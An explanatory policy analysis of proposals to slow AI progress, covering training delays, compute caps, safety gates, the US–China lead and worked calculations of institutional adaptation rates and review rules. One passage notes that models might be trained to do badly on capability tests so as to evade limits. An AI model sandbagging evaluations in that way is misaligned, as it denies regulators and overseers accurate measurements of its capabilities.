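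In the AI Futures model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. His view and the model's estimate are compatible if the next model arrives weeks late but later ones largely catch up. The security work alone may make the delay worthwhile.

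All these figures depend on how fast AI would progress without the rule. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI is slow to learn which research results have real value, because this is hard to check. In this variant, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the faster learning that the AI Futures Project assumes. This assumption alone changes the date by 20 months, at least four times the delay from a 60-to-90-day wait.

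The AI Futures Project's median estimate for this milestone is July 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The effect on the rate is also uncertain, because it depends on how far away the milestone was. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months cuts the average pace by 37 to 45% if the milestone was six months away, but by 12 to 17% if it was 25 months away.

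### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also published by the AI Futures Project, proposes the other rule, which would limit the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Nardo's 2023 cap limited the size of individual training runs, but this one also covers experiments, data generation and the AI agents that help with capabilities research.

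Enforcement would work in three steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long.
2. **Classification.** AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity sat idle.
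3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

Larsen and Dean argue that verified figures would let competitors trust a company that says it has slowed down. The weakest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work, which they acknowledge has no crisp definition and many edge cases.

In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring companies to reserve perhaps 25% of their compute for safety work and publish nearly all the code and results from it. This would discourage cheating, because a company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would be giving that research away to its competitors.

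Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities, by a year. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. In their example of a company without a cap, capabilities research uses 64% of compute, so the cap would cut research compute to less than a quarter of its old level. Bodkin and the AI Futures Project both model total compute as growing about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, research compute would return to its old level after 17 months. The delay should be shorter than that, because researchers keep the algorithms they already have and continue to find better ones.

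A fixed percentage cap therefore sets research compute back once, after which it grows as fast as before. To keep research compute at that reduced level, regulators would have to lower the cap from 15% to about 5% after one year and 2% after two.

The cap would also free computing power for customers. In another of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses for capabilities to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The added use could make more work for institutions that deal with deployed AI. Courts might see more AI-written filings, and employment offices might see more displaced workers, even though the next generation of models would arrive later.

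### Delays of months and lags of years

A delay doesn't have to be as long as an institution's lag. It only has to make up the difference between the lag and the time that is left anyway:

required delay = lag − time until the capability arrives

Suppose AI becomes able to automate nearly all white-collar work in July 2027, about seven months after Amodei's essay. Federal agencies that need 180 days from the essay's date to prepare for new patching deadlines could finish before then, without any delay to AI. A chain of legislators, standards bodies and inspectors that needs six years from the same date would require a delay of about five years and five months. If the capability arrives only in February 2029, as in Bodkin's model, the chain would still require a delay of almost four years.

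Neither rule comes close to this. Even the compute cap's one-year delay is shorter than the 16 months by which the EU postponed its first duties for high-risk AI systems. A five-month delay would hardly help the labour market. If workers moved to other work at the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimate for American routine jobs, 2.7% a year, about 1% of those affected would do so in that time.

The advocates' targets are longer than most of these delays, and they come from estimates of how much time AI safety needs. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period wouldn't provide it. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up a more durable regime. One candidate for that regime is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures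 Project's proposal for cooperation between the US and China. Semafor's *View* describes it as pausing development for a couple of years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

### Caps, safety gates and preparation

Amodei's fifth principle and the perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed earlier in November are both safety gates. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that on the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become.

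A gate stays closed until the required work is done, so regulators don't need to know the lag in advance, as they do with a cap or a fixed wait. Lifland still prefers compute caps for now, because researchers can't yet assess a model's risks well enough to avoid disputes over when to open the gate. But he thinks governments should still have the power to block dangerous models, since the alternative is to trust the companies.

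The disagreement is partly about timing. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. It would reward companies for choosing safer methods and let them proceed when the evidence for safety is strong. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk per month. Even at that limit, the risk adds up to about 11% over a year, and a regulator would have to distinguish 1% from 2% for a model unlike any before it.

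They also suggested a simpler rule under which companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This waiting period is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's. In the four-model example, a 270-day wait causes a 210-day delay, compared with 75 days for a 60-day wait.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts they would be effective. Companies could game the reports. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one that it treats as its real framework. He also reports that embedded evaluators aren't getting the full access companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

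Access matters particularly for the waiting period, because an evaluator checking it would have to know what every research team is doing with the new model. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic decides for itself where safety research ends and capabilities research begins. An auditor of compute use must also distinguish the two, but has a log of every job to start from.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes preparing now to pace AI self-improvement later, if automated AI research comes to pose serious risks (Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). Under its if-then rule, the government would first define which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. A company that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources to safer work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

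Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They therefore look for measures that would be inexpensive or useful for other reasons even if automated research turns out to be harmless, such as more expertise in government and technology that helps society withstand disruptions. Government expertise could shorten lags and the technology could widen the tolerable gap, so both would help whether or not anyone slows AI down. But they also warn that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now, so waiting for clearer evidence could rule it out.

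### How much delay the lead over China allows

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the US is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". On this view, the US shouldn't slow down by more than its lead.

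The view assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this assumption, which it says earlier work on pacing by the AI Futures Project, Leicht and Forethought's Avi Parrack had left open. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies did not train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and copy American methods that have already worked.

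The US could therefore give up between 6 and 14 months of its lead, depending on how much Chinese progress slows along with American progress. A 60-to-90-day waiting period causes a delay of up to five months, which is shorter than even the low end of that range. A compute cap causes a delay of a year, which is within the available lead only if Chinese companies lose most of what they now gain by following American ones.

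A compute cap also reduces the compute advantage behind the American lead. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which the Institute for Progress considers worth about 13 months. Cutting the American capabilities share from 64% to 15% would reduce the advantage in research compute to a factor of 3.75, if Chinese companies don't change how they use their own. If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, this corresponds to a lead of about six months. Distillation could reduce it further.

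ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before public release would preserve more of the lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy new models. But these delays don't slow capability growth inside American companies, so they don't address the risk of AI that improves itself unobserved.

The range could shift if copying becomes harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its countermeasures have cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures hold, Chinese companies would fall further behind and the US could slow down for longer.

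Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is large enough that competition with China is a weaker objection to a pause than Amodei suggests. Lifland agrees that slowing down is urgent but thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he wants. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

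## One set of lags, several target rates: a worked calculation

Whether a delay of five months or a year is enough depends on the target rate. To see how far apart target rates can lie, suppose that four institutions have to adapt to AI, with these lags:

- software patching: 0.5 years
- technical standards: 3 years
- legislation: 4 years
- school curricula: 6 years

Suppose also that each can trail the frontier by 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before the harm becomes unacceptable.

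All five numbers are assumptions. The lags for legislation and standards are at least plausible, since the EU AI Act took more than three years to become law and the bodies writing its standards hope to finish about three and a half years after the Commission's request. No comparable evidence supports the tolerable gap. According to the website Globaia, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The tolerable gap is three quarters of the difference between those two scores, and the models came out less than 14 months apart.

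Epoch AI puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The comparisons below keep to the earlier figure of 15.

### From 1.1 to 30 points a year

| How the institutions adapt | Calculation | Target rate (points a year) | Compared with the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one chain, with no new round until all four have finished | 15 ÷ 13.5 | 1.1 | 93% lower |
| Standards wait for the law, while patching and schools adapt separately | 15 ÷ 7 | 2.1 | 86% lower |
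| Side by side, and all must keep up | 15 ÷ 6 | 2.5 | 83% lower |
| Only patching matters | 15 ÷ 0.5 | 30 | Twice as high |

The same lags can therefore justify cutting the pace by more than 90% or allowing it to double. If 5 index points again correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the horizon would double every four and a half years at the lowest rate and every two months at the highest.

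The first row is an extreme case, because schools don't wait for software patches. The second is closer to how the AI Act works, and its result is only slightly below that of the third.

If a chain's stages overlap, like the successive laws in the earlier example, the slowest stage completes a round of changes every six years. If each round deals with 15 points of progress, the chain can also absorb 2.5 points a year. Unfinished work doesn't pile up at that rate, but each round still takes 13.5 years from start to finish, so the last institution trails by about 34 points rather than staying within 15.

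Halving all the lags doubles every rate in the table. The highest is still 27 times the lowest, so even perfect records of how fast institutions adapt would not settle disagreements about which row applies.

### Starting from a deficit

These rates apply only if institutions are not already too far behind. Suppose they trail by 30 points and can absorb 2.5 a year. Even if AI stopped improving, they would need 30 ÷ 2.5 = 12 years to catch up completely. Getting back to the tolerable gap of 15 points would take six years, or ten if AI still gained 1 point a year.

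At the present pace, institutions that absorb 2.5 points a year fall behind by another 12.5 points each year, so they accumulate a 30-point deficit in less than two and a half years.

Recovery could be faster if institutions work harder the further they fall behind. In the simplest model, with a six-year lag, a halt reduces the gap from 30 points to 15 in about four years.

### Which assumptions matter most

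The next table starts from the case where all four institutions adapt at the same time, which gives a target rate of 2.5 points a year, and changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Settings | Target rate (points a year) | Highest rate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose lag counts | All four institutions, or patching alone | 2.5–30 | 12 |
| Tolerable gap | 5 to 45 points | 0.8–7.5 | 9 |
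| All lags together | Doubled or halved | 1.25–5 | 4 |
| Schools' lag | 12 or 3 years | 1.25–3.75 | 3 |
| Existing deficit | 30 points with ten years to recover, or none | 1–2.5 | 2.5 |
| Order of adaptation | One chain, or side by side | 1.1–2.5 | 2.3 |
| Legislation's lag | 8 or 2 years | 1.9–2.5 | 1.3 |
| Lag of standards or of patching | Doubled or halved | 2.5 | 1 |

The two assumptions that most affect the target rate are both judgements about harm. Historical records can show that schools take six years to change their curricula, but not whether AI capability growth should be slowed to give them that time.

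The ranking depends partly on the settings. The table varies the tolerable gap by a factor of three in each direction and the lags by only a factor of two, because there are records to narrow down the lags and nothing to narrow down the gap. With equal ranges, the gap and the lags would have the same effect. The deficit would move to the top of the ranking if institutions had to recover within six years, since AI could then make no progress during that time.

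Halving the schools' lag raises the rate by only 50%, because legislation then becomes the binding constraint. Better data on patching or standards wouldn't change the result, as long as the tolerable gap is the same for every institution.

That is probably the least realistic assumption. If the allowed gap for patching were less than 1.25 points, patching would set the limit even though it adapts fastest. Open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks, and at the present pace AI gains 5 to 9 points in that time. If we use this more plausible range as the allowed gap, patching alone permits about 10 to 17.5 points of growth a year instead of 30. The present pace could then no longer double, and the permitted change would range from a cut of a third to a slight increase.

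Changing one assumption at a time also understates the total uncertainty. With a gap of 5 points, doubled lags and a single chain, the rate is 0.19 points a year. With a gap of 45 points, halved lags and only patching to consider, it is 180 points a year, almost a thousand times as high.

### Adjusting the pace

With so much uncertainty, a regulator could give a range, such as 1 to 5 points a year. The regulator would still have to pick a number within that range, because developers need to know what they may do this year. Lawmakers could use the range to set limits for a review board, which could then change the pace within those limits without a new law.

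Under such a review rule, the regulator sets a pace, measures the deficit and adjusts. Suppose the regulator believes that institutions can absorb 5 points a year, when they can really absorb 2.5, and that they start at the tolerable gap of 15 points. A fixed limit of 5 points lets the gap grow by 2.5 points every year. Under a review rule, the limit for each year might be

limit = 5 − 0.5 × (measured gap − 15)

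but never less than zero. Every point above the tolerable gap lowers the limit by half a point. The table shows the resulting gap, assuming that developers always use the full limit.

| End of year | Fixed limit of 5 | Review with current measurements | Review with four-year-old measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 15 | 52.5 | 20 | 11.3 |
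| 20 | 65 | 20 | 23.1 |

With current measurements, the gap settles at 20 points, where the formula gives a limit of 2.5. The rule leads to the right pace even though the regulator's initial estimate was double the correct value. To bring the gap all the way back to 15, the regulator would also have to lower that estimate.

Koh and Sanguanmoo give a theoretical argument for such rules. They show that a cap on growth that adjusts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know what companies will learn about a technology or how far their interests differ from society's. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their main model concerns learning whether a technology is dangerous, but they explain how to extend it to cases where waiting gives institutions time to reduce the harm.

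Lifland and colleagues propose a review rule for AI. Companies would have to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for outside customers and for published safety research. The minimum might be 70% for customers and 5% for safety research, with the safety share later rising to 25%. The government would measure the capability of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, perhaps with the ECI, and adjust the shares. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, though Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this.

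Their rule measures AI capability rather than the deficit, so it can show whether the limits on computing power produce the intended pace, but not whether institutions can absorb that pace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a similar gap, between AI capability and human control, and points out that showing it is widening would require measuring both on comparable scales. Nobody has such a scale for schools or legislatures, so a regulator would have to rely on substitutes such as backlogs, or surveys of how many schools have changed their exams.

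### When measurements arrive late

In the last column of the table, the regulator relies on measurements that are four years old. For the first five years they show a gap of 15 points, so AI advances at the full 5 points a year while the real gap nearly doubles. The limit later falls to zero for six years, although the gap has returned to 15 before the sixth year begins. The regulator then loosens the limit too much, and the gap reaches 34 points in year 24, higher than its first peak of 29.

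With continuous adjustment, such swings die out only if

strength of the response × delay < π/2

The response here is 0.5 a year, so the delay has to be shorter than about three years for the gap to stabilize. The limit is slightly lower if reviews are annual. A response of 0.2 would be stable even with a four-year delay, but the gap would settle at 27.5 points instead of 20.

Epidemics can behave in the same way. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) models a government that tightens or relaxes restrictions on movement according to the number of infections. Control becomes unstable if the information arrives too late. The limit on the delay is again π/2, this time multiplied by the average time a person stays infectious.

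With a long delay, the regulator also has to act early. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, calculated that active cases peaked at 8 times their level when the government imposed its lockdown in Italy, and at 10 times in France. A government in France's position would have to lock down when cases were a tenth of what its hospitals could handle. Similarly, at AI's present pace, institutions that absorb 2.5 points a year fall 12.5 points further behind during a one-year delay. To keep the gap within 15 points, the regulator would have to intervene when the measured gap was 2.5.

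A delay that is harmless at first may become too long if AI progress accelerates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. The first half takes about 15 months and the second about 3. A regulator who reviewed progress once a year would find AI less than halfway through this progression at the first review and past the endpoint at the second. A limit in force between reviews could prevent this, but a rule that restricts developers only after a review finds a problem could not.

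Slowing AI down makes its pace harder to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of Claude Opus 5 extends about 3 points either way. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points. At 15 points a year, progress exceeds this margin within four months, but at 2.5 points a year it takes almost two years, and at 1.1 almost four. Models tested on the same benchmarks may share some of their errors, which would shorten these times. But Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points. A revision alone could make a developer appear to have broken the limit.

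### A working example in the EU carbon market

The EU already uses a review rule for carbon emissions. Companies in its carbon market need allowances to emit carbon dioxide and can save unused ones. By 2015 they had saved roughly 1.8 billion, and prices were low. The European Commission proposed a reserve that would automatically adjust the supply of allowances.

As Carbon Market Watch (2026) explains, the Commission calculates the surplus each year, and the reserve then raises or lowers the number of allowances auctioned in the year ahead. When the surplus is above a set threshold, the reserve withholds a fixed share of it, according to Perino, Willner and colleagues. Nobody has to negotiate the size of each adjustment. The rule has a built-in delay because auctions in a given year depend on the surplus at the beginning of the year before, according to *Procrastinating Reform*.

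In a separate policy brief, Perino argues that the reserve makes the market less stable. A company that expects allowances to become scarce saves more of them. This increases the measured surplus, so the reserve withholds more allowances and makes them even scarcer.

AI companies could also hold back new models until after a review. If the regulator measured the deficit by the work institutions had not yet done, the deficit would then look small, and the regulator would allow a faster pace just before the new models created more work.

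An automatic adjustment also removes the temptation to wait. Shertzer and Prager (2007) found in *Delay in fishery management* that fishery managers who learn that a stock is shrinking often hesitate to reduce catches, because the cuts are unpopular and a good year might make them unnecessary. Such delays reduce later catches, lengthen the recovery and make a collapse more likely. A regulator who has to tell AI companies to slow down would face similar pressure.

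### Fixing the dates or the deficit

Under a fixed pace, everyone knows when a given capability may arrive, but the deficit depends on how well institutions cope. A review rule limits the deficit, but nobody knows in advance how long it will delay AI.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses the same trade-off for the risk of losing control of AI. If a rule fixes how companies divide their computing power, capabilities arrive on known dates, but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If the rule caps the monthly risk instead, the arrival dates depend on that productivity. In Gan's scenario, a regulator can promise both a cap on risk and a delay of at most 12 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

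A regulator who wanted to promise both a maximum deficit and a maximum delay would likewise need a lower bound on how much institutions can absorb each year. If institutions trail by 30 points and absorb 2.5 a year, AI capability growth has to stop for six years before they are back within 15 points. For a one-year halt to be enough, they would have to absorb 15 points in that year, six times as much.
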